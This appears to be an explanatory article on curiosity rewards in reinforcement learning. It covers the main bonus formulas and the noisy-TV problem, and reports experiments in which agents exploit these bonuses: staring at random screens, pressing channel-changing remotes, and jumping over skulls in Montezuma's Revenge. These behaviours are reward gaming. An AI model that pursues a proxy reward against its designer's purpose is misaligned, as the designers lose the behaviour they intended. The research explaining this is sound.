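# Exploitable curiosity rewards and whether they show intrinsic motivation in machines to be a designed proxy

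## What is a curiosity reward?

A curiosity reward is a number that an artificial agent receives for encountering something new, surprising or informative, whether or not this helps with any task. Curiosity rewards are also called intrinsic rewards or exploration bonuses. They are part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error. Researchers first built them into learning machines around 1990, and returned to them in the 2010s to help agents with video games in which points are rare.

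### Agents, rewards and returns

The agent is the system that learns, and its environment is everything it interacts with. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as the current image on a game screen, and picks an action, such as pushing the joystick. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that might be 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for everything else. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. The agent learns by changing its policy to get more reward.

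"More" here refers to the long run. The quantity that the agent tries to make as large as possible is the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard formula for the return from step t onwards:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

R stands for the reward at each step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, only the next reward matters. If it is close to 1, distant rewards matter nearly as much as near ones. With γ at 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 that comes a hundred steps after the next one adds about 0.37 to the return. An agent with a high discount factor can therefore learn to pass up a small reward now for a larger one later.

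Barto (2012) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning theory takes the reward function as given, and that almost any bounded function from situations to numbers will do. Someone who wants a program to play backgammon can write a function that returns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Reward for the outcome that defines the task is called extrinsic reward or task reward. A curiosity reward enters the learning procedure at the same point, but its size depends on the agent's own experience or state of knowledge, such as how often the agent has been in a situation before or how badly it predicted what it now sees.

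### Why rare rewards are hard to find

An agent that has never received a reward has nothing to learn from. To find rewards, many systems usually take the action that currently looks best and occasionally take a random one. This works when a few random actions soon lead to a reward, but it fails in practice when the reward comes only after a long chain of correct moves. If an agent has four actions to choose from and must make twenty correct choices in a row, random play will succeed about once in a trillion attempts.

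The standard example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari 2600 game in which the player moves through rooms full of traps. The first level has 24 rooms. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that the game's rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under the best play. Before *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016), most published agents had an average score close to zero and had never seen most of the rooms. Bellemare's team added a bonus for unfamiliar screens, and within 50 million frames of play their agent had learned to get through 15 rooms consistently. Two years later, the best agent of Burda and colleagues, which used a different curiosity reward, often found 22. These bonuses gave the agents something to learn from on the way to the game's rare rewards.

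### Where the term comes from

The psychological term "intrinsic motivation" arose in opposition to the two accounts of behaviour that dominated the field in the mid-twentieth century. B. F. Skinner and his followers explained the behaviour of animals and people by external rewards such as food or money. Clark Hull explained it by bodily drives such as hunger and thirst, and held that behaviour is strengthened when it reduces a drive. Neither account easily explained why an animal explores when it has no need to. Harry Harlow reported in 1950 that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at mechanical puzzles, and learn to unlatch them without error, even though they got no food or water for it. Barto notes that Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, two later psychologists of motivation, credit Harlow with the first use of the term "intrinsic motivation". Other experimenters found that rats would cross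 electrified grids to reach unfamiliar spaces, and that monkeys would press a bar to look out of a window.

A follower of Hull could answer that exploring had become pleasant only because it had led to food in the past. But infants explore so soon after birth that they have had little time to learn this association. Learned associations also fade unless something renews them, whereas the opportunity to explore stays attractive. Daniel Berlyne, who gathered much of this evidence, proposed that novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity make a thing worth exploring. He thought that moderate amounts attract most, since completely familiar things are boring and completely unfamiliar ones are confusing or unpleasant. Decades later, researchers expressed several of these properties as formulas.

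*Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes the first of the experiments on intrinsic motivation that Deci published in 1971. Twenty-four participants worked on spatial puzzles in three sessions. In the second session, one group earned a dollar for each puzzle solved, while the other group was never told about any payment. To measure intrinsic motivation, Deci compared how long participants kept working on the puzzles during a break in the sessions, when the experimenter had left the room and they could have read a magazine instead. He timed them secretly. After the payments stopped, the paid group's time on the puzzles had fallen more than the unpaid group's, though the experiment was small and the result only marginally significant. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) cites a later meta-analysis, which Ryan and Deci co-wrote, as evidence that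 nearly every kind of tangible reward has the same effect when people expect it for performing a task. The paper defines intrinsic motivation as doing something "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence", which does not obviously fit a machine whose every action serves to collect reward.

### Artificial curiosity in 1990 and 1991

Some programs measured how interesting things were before curiosity rewards existed. Douglas Lenat's AM (1976) guided its search with hand-written rules for what counts as interesting. In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber, working at the Technical University of Munich, instead used the machine's own errors. His design, which he reviews in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (2010), had two neural networks. A world model predicted the next input from earlier inputs and actions, and a controller chose the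 actions. Part of the controller's reward was proportional to the world model's error.

The two networks were meant to drive each other's learning. The controller learns to bring about situations that the world model predicts badly, and the world model improves by training on them. As its errors shrink, so does the reward, and the controller turns to another part of the environment, a change that Schmidhuber called boredom. The design needed no separate mechanism for exploring, because the controller could learn to explore through the same procedure it used to learn to reach ordinary goals.

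Schmidhuber's *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) identified a flaw in the 1990 design. Where part of an environment is random, the world model keeps making errors, and the controller keeps collecting reward for them even though there is nothing to learn. Later writers called this the noisy-TV problem. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding changes in the world model's reliability instead of its errors. An extra module estimated how far the predictions could be trusted in each situation, and the controller's reward was the change in that estimate after each new observation. He tested the system in a small artificial world of 100 states, some of which reacted to the agent in a fixed way and some at random. The error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where its predictions could still improve. However,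 random search is a weak baseline, and the paper does not compare the system with the 1990 design.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004) adopted the psychologists' vocabulary more fully. It describes an agent with a simulated eye and hand in a playroom containing a light switch, a ball, a bell, blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey. The agent earned a bonus for changes in light or sound, in proportion to how unexpected they were. It would repeat a new effect until it could produce and predict it reliably, then move on, building up a stock of skills. An agent starting from nothing needs a sequence of fourteen actions to make the monkey cry out, but the problem is much shorter for one that already knows how to work the lights, the music and the bell. Chentanez, Barto and Singh wanted machines to develop a broad competence that would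 serve for many later tasks, as children seem to do through play.

### Four families of curiosity reward

Most curiosity rewards belong to one of four families, which differ in what they measure.

A prediction-error bonus measures how wrong the agent's forecast of its next observation was. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, use the squared distance between forecast and outcome:

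bonus = (η/2) × ‖predicted − observed‖²

The constant η sets the scale. Suppose that the observation is a single number, that η is 1, and that the agent predicted 3 and saw 5: the bonus is 2. A correct forecast earns nothing. An agent in a maze that has learned to expect a corridor behind every door gets a large bonus for the first door that opens on a hall. (In the system of Pathak's team the forecast concerns a condensed description of the screen, and not the separate pixels.)

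A count-based bonus depends on how often the agent has already been in the same state s:

bonus = 1/√N(s)

N(s) is the number of visits. The first visit to a room earns 1, the fourth earns a half and the hundredth a tenth. This works for a small maze, but in a video game exactly the same image rarely recurs, so nearly every count would stay at zero or one. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They train a model to estimate how probable each screen is, and calculate the pseudo-count from how much that estimate rises after one more sighting. If it rises from 1/10 to 2/11, the pseudo-count is 1, because a screen seen once in ten observations and again in the eleventh would have those frequencies. Similar screens partly share their counts, so a familiar room with an enemy in a new position is no longer treated as a new place.

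Information gain measures how much an observation x changes the agent's beliefs. The agent spreads its belief over several hypotheses h about how its world works, and the bonus is the distance between the beliefs after the observation and the beliefs before it (the Kullback–Leibler divergence):

bonus = Σ p(h | x) × log₂( p(h | x) / p(h) )

The sum runs over all the hypotheses. Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. If the coin lands tails, the agent knows it is fair and gains one bit, and further tosses bring no more reward. If it lands heads, the agent's belief in the two-headed coin rises from a half to two thirds, a gain of only about 0.08 bits.

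Learning progress is the fall in the agent's prediction error as it learns:

bonus = eₙ − eₙ₊₁

Here eₙ is the error on some event before the agent takes in new information, and eₙ₊₁ is the error on the same event afterwards. Schmidhuber gives the example of a world of red and blue boxes. Each red box holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and the blue boxes hold noise. If opening a red box reduces the error from 0.8 to 0.5, the agent receives a reward of 0.3. Opening a blue box leaves the error unchanged and brings no reward, so the agent learns to open the next red box. In later work, Schmidhuber measures the improvement as the number of bits saved when the agent finds a shorter description of everything it has observed so far. This version is called compression progress.

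The families overlap. Bellemare's team treat information gain as one measure of learning progress, and they link it to counting by proving that, for a suitable model, the information gain from a screen is never larger than one divided by its pseudo-count. This matters in practice because earlier theoretical work had shown that a bonus which shrinks as fast as 1/N cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour, since the agent stops exploring too early. The square root in the count-based formula makes the bonus fade more slowly.

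### With a task and without one

Usually the curiosity reward comes on top of the task reward:

total reward = extrinsic reward + weight × curiosity reward

The agent then learns a policy for the total reward as usual. The weight on the bonus is a matter of judgement. If it is too small, the agent searches almost at random; if it is too large, the agent explores when it could be scoring. Bellemare and colleagues tried several values and settled on 0.05. With that weight and a small constant added to the count, a screen with a pseudo-count of zero earned a bonus of 0.5, and one with a pseudo-count of 100 earned about 0.005. Even a well-chosen weight does not guarantee better results on the task. Schmidhuber concedes that one can always construct an environment in which curiosity makes an agent do worse.

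Researchers can also leave out the task reward. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* with the curiosity reward alone, and it got through a good part of the first level. Burda and colleagues trained agents the same way on *Montezuma's Revenge*. These agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run reached 21. They also scored some points, because picking up a key earns points and lets the agent open a door to somewhere new. But once picking up the key had become routine, the agents had no more reason to do it, and their scores were not consistently high.

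Some of the people who built these systems wanted more than better scores. Schmidhuber likens such agents to scientists and artists, and credits them with a desire of their own to understand the world better. Barto says that a learning machine can be motivated to learn, and that it can have an analogue of intrinsic motivation. In its strongest form, the idea is that a curiosity reward gives a machine goals of its own, beyond the tasks that people set it. Yet agents can collect a great deal of curiosity reward by doing things that no one would call exploring. A sceptic will say that the reward is only the designer's stand-in for exploration, in a machine that doesn't care whether it finds anything out. Does the ease with which agents exploit these rewards count against the idea that they give machines goals of their own?

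## Why does a curious agent stop in front of a noisy television?

A prediction-error bonus normally shrinks as the agent's predictions improve. But the agent can't learn to predict the next picture on a television that shows random noise, so it keeps collecting the bonus for as long as it watches.

### How the bonus rises and falls

Suppose a door always opens on a red wall. On the first visit, the agent's world model predicts something else, so the agent earns a bonus. The agent becomes more likely to open that door again, while the model learns to predict the wall. After several visits, the bonus is close to zero and the agent moves on to other doors, which Schmidhuber called boredom.

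Suppose there is a screen behind the door with a single pixel, which turns black (0) or white (1) with equal probability at every step. If the bonus is the squared error, the model's best forecast is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5 and so gives a bonus of 0.25. (Always forecasting white would give an average squared error of 0.5.) Training moves the model towards 0.5 but can't improve it further, so the bonus stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches. Error that no amount of learning removes is called irreducible noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, while error that more experience would remove is called epistemic uncertainty.

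The same thing happens if the bonus depends on probabilities. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define it as the surprisal of the new observation, which is large when the model considered that observation unlikely:

bonus = −log p(next observation | current observation, action)

Suppose that a television jumps at random between eight channels, and that the model has correctly learned to give each channel a probability of one eighth. Measured in bits, every jump earns a bonus of 3, because log₂ 8 = 3. With sixteen channels the bonus would be 4. The average surprisal under a perfect model is the entropy of the event, the standard measure of how unpredictable it is. Burda and colleagues draw the consequence that an agent with a perfect model will seek out whatever has the highest entropy. Such an agent has nothing left to learn about its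 world, and the bonus sends it to the most random part. (In their experiments they use the squared error, which corresponds to surprisal if the model's errors follow a bell curve of fixed width.)

### A hundred rooms and one television

Some arithmetic shows why even a weak source of noise wins in the end. Suppose that a maze has 100 rooms. Each room pays 1 on the first visit and half as much on each later visit as on the one before, because the model gets better at forecasting it. The most that one room can ever pay is

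1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

and the most that the whole maze can pay is 200, however long the agent wanders through it. One of the rooms also contains the one-pixel television, which pays 0.25 per step. After 800 steps in front of it the agent has collected 200, as much as the maze could ever have paid, and the next step brings another 0.25.

At first, entering a new room gives the agent four times as much reward as a step in front of the television, and a second visit gives twice as much. If every room were one step away from every other, and the agent knew each room's reward in advance, it would visit all 100 rooms twice before settling in front of the screen. Real agents lack these advantages. If the next new room is more than four steps away through familiar corridors, the trip yields less reward per step than the television's 0.25, so the television is already the better choice. The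 agent also learns only from rewards it has received, and it has received them from the screen at every step but never from rooms it has not found. Its policy can therefore settle on the television while most of the maze is still unexplored.

Discounting future rewards changes the totals, but the agent still ends up at the screen. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching the screen forever is worth 0.25/(1 − 0.99), or 25. Once the agent has been in every room ten times, visiting all 100 again would earn less than 0.1 in total. An agent familiar with its maze will therefore leave it for the screen. Its learning procedure has worked, since it has found the behaviour with the highest return. However, the designer chose the bonus to make the agent explore, and the agent has stopped exploring. Behaviour that scores highest on a reward while defeating the reward's purpose is called a degenerate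 optimum.

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) observed this in a 30-by-30 grid, a world nearly as simple as the maze. In each cell, the agent sees a picture of 200 black or white pixels. Cells in the learnable left half show the same picture on every visit, while cells in the noisy right half show a new random picture each time. The agent starts on the noisy side, one step from the border, and its world model trains on whatever it sees for 35,000 steps. An agent with a prediction-error bonus stopped going to the learnable half within the first few thousand steps. At the end, its model's average error on the learnable pictures was 7.11, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random.

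Predicting 0.5 for every pixel would give an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, so the curious agent's model did no better on the learnable half than a model that had never seen it. Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that moving at random works unusually well here, because the grid has no walls and a random walk soon reaches the learnable half. But the curious agent was led away from that half by its bonus, even though it could have reached it just as easily.

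### Leaves in a breeze

In his 2010 review, Schmidhuber wrote that he had optimistically assumed in his first design that the world model would improve wherever its errors were high. He illustrated the mistake with two extreme cases. An agent sitting in the dark can soon predict everything it will see, while one watching a screen of white noise can predict nothing, though it receives a great deal of information by the classical measures of information theory. Schmidhuber considers both situations boring because neither leaves the agent anything to learn. A prediction-error bonus fades in the dark room, as it should, but it wrongly keeps rewarding the agent for watching the screen.

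In 2017, Pathak and colleagues described an agent watching the leaves of a tree move in a breeze. To predict the position of every leaf in the image, the agent would need a model of the wind, which is very hard to build. Its prediction error stays high, so it stays curious about leaves that make no difference to anything it does. Pathak's team called this an "artificial curiosity trap" and noted that novelty bonuses suffer from it too. They knew of Schmidhuber's proposal to reward improvement instead of error, but thought no one had a computationally feasible way to measure improvement. So they kept the reward for error and changed what the agent has to predict.

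Pathak's team began by asking what can change an agent's observations. Some changes come from things the agent controls, and others come from things it does not control but that can affect it, such as a vehicle with another driver. The leaves belong to a third group, which the agent does not control and which does not affect it. The team wanted a bonus that ignores this group and responds to the other two.

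One proposed solution, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, consists of three neural networks. An encoder condenses what the agent sees, four consecutive small greyscale images, into 288 numbers called features. An inverse model takes the features from before and after an action and predicts which action the agent took. A forward model takes the earlier features and the actual action and predicts the later features. The forward model's error is the bonus. The inverse model's predictions don't directly affect the bonus, but the encoder learns from them which features to keep.

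Suppose the agent turns left. The walls slide right across its field of view, and the inverse model can infer the left turn from this movement. The leaves flutter the same way whatever the agent does, so information about them doesn't improve the inference, and training doesn't push the encoder to represent them. If the features leave out the leaves, the forward model doesn't predict them, and their movements add nothing to the bonus.

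To test this, Pathak's team used a maze of nine rooms from the video game *Doom*, in which the agent started 270 steps from its goal. They covered 40% of every image with white noise. The agent with the module still learned to reach the goal every time. An otherwise similar agent that forecast raw pixels had also solved the maze without the noise, but did much worse with it. The module can therefore filter out noise that would otherwise drown out the useful part of the bonus. The test doesn't show whether the module resists a trap, because the noise covered the same part of the image wherever the agent went, and the agent couldn't get more of it by moving or taking any other action.

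The filter also has a drawback. Burda and colleagues warn that features learned this way may leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. For example, Pathak's team wanted the bonus to respond to the vehicle with another driver, but information about that vehicle is useful for the inverse model's task only if its movements help to reveal what the agent just did.

### What a remote control changes

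In a variation, the agent has a remote control, so one of its actions switches the television to a random channel. The agent controls when the picture changes, but not what it changes to.

This is enough to defeat the module. Suppose the agent presses the button and the screen changes from a football match to a weather map. The inverse model has to infer the action from the two images, and the best clue is that the screen has changed. It can detect the change only if the two images have different features, so the encoder learns to keep information about what is on the screen. The forward model then has to predict that information. Its input includes the button press but nothing that indicates which channel will come up, so it keeps making errors, and every press produces a bonus. The module doesn't filter out this noise because it removes only what is unrelated to the agent's actions, and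 the agent's button presses cause the channel changes.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, distinguished noise already in the environment from noise that the agent triggers, and measured how much the second kind reduces exploration. They used a version of *MountainCar*, a standard test in which a weak car has to build up speed to get out of a valley. They divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited during training. With a curiosity reward like the one Pathak's team designed, the agent visited 90.9% of the bins. When they added an action that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers, the agent visited only 12.8%.

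A frozen car cannot reach new positions, so part of that loss has nothing to do with curiosity. But agents with six other curiosity rewards had the same control, and each lost a smaller share of its coverage. The least affected agent, which used a form of learning progress that Hou's team had designed, lost about an eighth.

The problem also appears in more complex games. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) added an action to *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* that replaced the next image of the game with unrelated photographs. They trained several agents on curiosity rewards alone. The agent with Pathak's features did better than one that predicted raw pixels without the extra action, but both fell into the trap when it was available.

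### A television in a maze

The best-known test of the remote control came earlier, in 2018, when Burda and colleagues carried out the thought experiment by putting a television in a maze.

The experiment used an existing three-dimensional maze with nine rooms, built with the game engine Unity. The agent starts in the room farthest from the goal and can move forward, turn its view 15 degrees to the left or right, or do nothing. It receives a task reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. Before the researchers added a television, agents with only the task reward never found the goal. Agents that also received a curiosity bonus based on prediction error usually learned to reach it every time.

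Burda's team then added the television, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. They tested two types of agent, each with and without the television. One type forecast the features that Pathak's team had introduced. The other forecast random features, which come from a neural network that keeps its random initial settings. Random features have the advantage of staying fixed while the world model learns to forecast them, but they have no mechanism for leaving out the television.

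The researchers report that the television slowed learning "drastically" with either type of features. When the experiment ran for long enough, however, some agents learned to reach the goal consistently despite the television.

The task reward probably helped them escape, because an agent that reached the goal by luck had a reason to return. Their policies also chose actions partly at random, which probably helped by occasionally taking an agent away from the screen. An agent with only a curiosity reward would have just the help of random actions. The curves that Burda's team published are averages of only three runs, too few to estimate how often agents escape.

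The experiment shows that a television can take away most of a curious agent's advantage, even when the agent is also rewarded for its task. It cannot show how common such traps are, because Burda's team built the maze to illustrate the problem after failing to see it in ordinary games.

### Three sources of lasting error

A television is random, but an agent can get stuck in the same way in a world without any randomness. Burda and colleagues point out that error also lasts when the learning algorithm is poor, the model is too limited to learn the pattern, or information is hidden from the agent.

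An event is truly random if the present state of the world doesn't determine its outcome. The usual example is the decay of a radioactive atom. Neither a better model nor better sensors would help the agent predict it, because this source of error is entirely in the world.

A weak model can make an orderly world look random. Schmidhuber's example is the digits of π. A short program can calculate any number of them, but a model that only looks for statistical patterns in the last few digits will guess the next one no better than chance. A screen showing the digits would hold the attention of an agent with such a model as well as white noise would, while an agent whose model could discover the program would soon find it boring. Schmidhuber had already noted in 1991 that some parts of an environment follow rules that are much harder to learn than others. He wanted his system to start with the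 easy parts, but a bonus for error sends it to the hard parts first if those produce the largest errors.

Whether information is hidden depends on what the agent can observe. A single image from the video game *Pong* shows where the ball is, but not which way it is moving. A model that receives one image at a time cannot predict where the ball will be next, even though the current state of the game determines it. Burda's team therefore gave their agents the four most recent images, which show the ball's direction and make its movement predictable without changing the game.

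The policy cannot tell these cases apart, because the bonus depends only on the size of the error. Mavor-Parker and colleagues use a standard result from statistics to split the expected squared error of a forecast into three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the spread of the outcomes themselves. Bias is the distance between the true average outcome and the forecast that the model would make on average, over all the experience it might have had. Variance is how much the forecast depends on the particular experience that the model did have. A model that is too simple for the pattern has a large bias, and for an agent that cannot see which way the ball is moving, the direction counts as noise. Variance is the part that shrinks as experience accumulates, so a curious agent should go where the variance is large. The bonus sends it to where the sum is large. (Some later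 methods try to estimate the noise and subtract it.)

Whether a curious agent gets trapped therefore depends largely on how its designer built it. Bhaskara and Wang note that the level at which a model's error settles includes both the noise and everything that model cannot learn. A more capable network or an extra sensor could lower that level, and might free the agent from a trap without any change to the reward. This applies even to most of the televisions in these experiments, because computer simulations normally get their noise from a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic program. An agent that knew the program and could see its internal state could predict every picture.

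Mavor-Parker and colleagues found a trap of this sort that no researcher had planted, in the Atari game *Bank Heist*. The player drives a getaway car through a maze and robs banks. Whenever the car leaves the maze at the side of the screen and comes back, the banks appear in new places. The car can also drop dynamite, and the agent could not predict when it would explode. An agent with Pathak's module and no task reward learned to drive in and out of the maze repeatedly, dropping dynamite, and it covered much less of the maze than before. Since Atari games are deterministic programs, someone who could read the console's memory could presumably have worked out where the banks would appear next, but the agent saw only the screen.

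## Why do rewards for novelty also attach to noise?

A count-based bonus depends only on how often the agent has been in a state before. The agent makes no predictions, so it can't get stuck on its own prediction errors. Whether it still gets stuck on a noisy television depends on how many different pictures the screen can show.

### Why the bonus falls with the square root

Bellemare and colleagues took the 1/√N bonus from a 2008 algorithm by Strehl and Littman, which adds it to the agent's estimate of an action's expected reward. After an agent has tried an action N times, the likely error in its estimate of the action's average reward is proportional to 1/√N. By adding a bonus of this size, the agent treats every action as about as good as it could plausibly be. If a rarely tried action turns out to be bad, a few more tries reveal this and the bonus shrinks.

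The argument depends on the agent returning to the same state often enough for the count to grow. A television that jumps at random between ten channels meets this condition. A prediction-error bonus would last forever here, but the count-based bonus falls to 0.03 once the agent has seen each channel 1,000 times, whatever order they appeared in.

### Ten thousand steps in a maze or in front of a screen

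Suppose an agent has 10,000 steps to spend. In a maze of 100 rooms, it can visit each room 100 times. One room then pays

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√100 ≈ 18.6

and the whole maze pays about 1,860. If the agent instead watches a television that cycles through ten frames, it sees each frame 1,000 times. Each frame pays about 62 in total, so the television pays about 620, and the agent does better in the maze.

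If the television picks each frame at random from a million possibilities, only about 50 of the frames over 10,000 steps will be repeats. The agent receives the full bonus of 1 on nearly every step, for a total close to 10,000.

| Where the agent spends 10,000 steps | Possible states | Visits to each | Total bonus | Bonus on the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 100 | 100 | about 1,860 | 0.10 |
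| Television with ten frames | 10 | 1,000 | about 620 | 0.03 |
| Television with a million frames | 1,000,000 | usually 0, sometimes 1 | nearly 10,000 | almost always 1 |

When the steps far outnumber the states, the total reward is roughly 2 × √(states × steps). A television with 100 frames would therefore give as much reward as the maze, and one with 400 frames nearly twice as much. A screen with only 20 black or white pixels can show 2²⁰ different pictures, which is slightly more than a million. An agent could in principle exhaust these, since after a hundred million steps it would have seen each picture about a hundred times. It could never exhaust the 200-pixel pictures in the grid of Bhaskara and Wang, which have more than 10⁶⁰ possible versions.

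Noise can also make a place the agent already knows appear as many different states. *CIG* (2026) describes a test maze in which one action repaints the walls in random colours. The agent can keep producing new observations without moving.

Resetting the agent's counts makes even a small source of noise more attractive. If the counts return to zero every 100 steps, the ten-frame television gives a total reward of about 5,020 over the 10,000 steps instead of 620. The maze's total also rises, but only if the agent keeps reaching rooms it hasn't entered since the last reset. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021) tested agents with and without resets in a world where the action "drop" made a ball change colour at random. The agents with resets came to favour that action, while those without behaved essentially at random whether or not there was noise, so keeping the counts did not solve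 the problem. Hou and colleagues see a related weakness in bonuses that count visits only within the current episode. Early on, when the memory is nearly empty, these bonuses send the agent to random states and waste many of its steps.

### What counts as the same state

In these examples, two frames are the same only if every pixel matches. The pseudo-count of Bellemare and colleagues uses a looser standard, which comes from the density model, the model that estimates how probable each screen is. Call the estimate ρ before the agent sees a screen and ρ′ after one more sighting. If the model were simply counting, with N sightings of that screen among n in total, the two estimates would be

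ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

Solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

The jump from ρ to ρ′ is large when the screen is new to the model and tiny when it is familiar. Bellemare's team tried this on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The cars were in different positions at each crossing, so the exact image changed. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side still started near zero and grew with the number of crossings, but it stayed well below the true number.

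The same formula gives only a small bonus for a new picture on the 20-pixel television if the density model treats the pixels as independent and tracks only how often each one is black. After 10,000 random pictures, each pixel has been black about half the time, so the model gives every possible picture a probability of about one in a million. Seeing a picture once more raises the estimate for each pixel's colour from 0.5 to 0.50005, which raises the probability of the whole picture by 0.2%. The pseudo-count is therefore about 500, and the bonus is about 0.045, whereas exact counts would give a bonus of 1 because the agent has almost certainly never seen the picture before.

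This density model would keep the agent from getting stuck at the television, but it would also treat a useful picture like noise. It gives all million pictures the same probability, so if the screen suddenly showed a map of the maze, the bonus would again be 0.045. To distinguish a map from noise, a model would need some information about what maps look like.

Bellemare and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of density model implies a measure of distance between states, and that they had not studied where this measure comes from. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) argue more strongly that if there are more possible objects than a system can ever encounter, count-based novelty depends completely on how someone has chosen to group or smooth them. The 20-pixel screen supports their argument, because the same picture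 can count as new or familiar depending on that choice.

In other methods, designers make the same choice at a different step. *Visual novelty, curiosity, and intrinsic reward in machine learning and the brain* (2019) describes some that sort similar images into bins before counting, either by clustering them or with a hash function, a rule that converts each image into a short code. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) treats such a hash as another density model. A designer who picks a hash decides which differences between images the agent will be rewarded for finding. If the agent counts features from an encoder like the one in Pathak's curiosity module instead of pixels, the encoder also determines which differences are rewarded.

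*GRIMGEP* (2020) studied agents that practise by choosing goal images and trying to reproduce them. Two existing methods for choosing these images, one of them count-based, favoured images that looked new. In a three-dimensional world with a television, both picked images of the switched-on television too often, which made the agents gradually lose skills they had learned.

### Predicting a random network

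Random network distillation, the method with which Burda and colleagues often reached 22 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, estimates novelty without a density model or a hash. It uses two neural networks. The first, the target, keeps its random initial settings forever. It converts each observation into a list of numbers that has no particular meaning. The second, the predictor, sees the same observation and learns to produce the same list. The bonus is the predictor's error:

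bonus = ‖predictor(observation) − target(observation)‖²

The predictor trains on whatever the agent sees, so it gets good at copying the target's output for familiar rooms but stays bad at it for rooms unlike any it has trained on. Burda's team checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, with varying numbers of examples of one other digit, and measured its error on new images of that digit. The error fell as the number of examples rose, so it works as a rough inverse count of those examples.

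The method was a response to the noisy-TV problem. A fixed network always gives the same output for the same image, so randomness in that output can't keep the error high. Hidden information and too simple a model can't either, because the predictor gets the same input as the target and can be large enough to copy it. The remaining error comes mainly from training on too few similar images, which is the sign of novelty that Burda and colleagues wanted. Imperfect training can also leave some error, which is useful in one respect, because a perfect training procedure might make the predictor copy the target exactly, leaving no error even for new images.

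To find out how much the prediction task matters, Burda's team ran a second agent, identical except that its predictor had to forecast the target's output for the next observation. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent with random network distillation averaged 8,152 points, the agent with no curiosity bonus 2,497, and the forecasting agent 400, so the forecasting bonus lowered the score. The forecasting agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had set the game to occasionally repeat the previous action at random, so near the boundary the agent could never be sure which room it would be in next. Random network distillation does not reward that uncertainty, because both rooms soon become familiar.

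The method still fails when the noise keeps producing new images. A predictor can memorise the target's outputs for ten television frames, but white noise shows it a different image at every step. Whether the bonus fades then depends on how well the predictor generalises from one noisy image to the next. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), an agent in a maze carried a television and could look at white noise whenever it chose. Watching the television earned the highest bonus of the situations compared.

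*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) found that an agent with random network distillation spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the television as an agent that tried to reach a given goal. It visited 91% of the possible states, compared with 36% for the other agent, but the television had created many of those states, so coverage alone would be a misleading measure of exploration. The television did moderate harm to task performance, lowering the distracted agent's success rate by about 11% and the goal-directed agent's by 8%. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, a reward that discounts noise did better than either random network distillation or visit counts.

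Random network distillation also has a measure of similarity, but no one chooses it directly. It depends on the target's random settings and on how the predictor happens to generalise. Burda and colleagues had to rescale the observations carefully because the target's output might otherwise hardly vary between images. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two serious drawbacks of the method, which are that the target must be initialised properly and that the bonus disappears once the predictor generalises well enough. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) still considers it a strong method, but finds that seemingly small choices about the random network can substantially change how well an agent explores.

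### Jumping over skulls

Burda and colleagues found that once their agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often began interacting repeatedly with hazards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it would jump back and forth over a moving skull, slip between laser gates, and step on and off disappearing bridges. Its behavior in *Pitfall!* was similar. The researchers suggest that such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, so the predictor has had little training on them.

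A novelty bonus can draw an agent to danger even without noise. The bonus measures how rare a situation is in the agent's own history. An agent that is bad at dodging skulls dies soon after meeting one, so it collects few images of being alive next to a skull and many of empty corridors. The danger can keep that situation rare for a long time. The set-up may also have encouraged the agent's habit of staying near skulls. Burda's team didn't cut off the curiosity return when a game ended, because they wanted the agent to risk difficult manoeuvres, so when it died it lost only the time it took to get back to something new. They noticed the habit while watching the agent and didn't measure how often it occurred.

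### Paying language models for novelty

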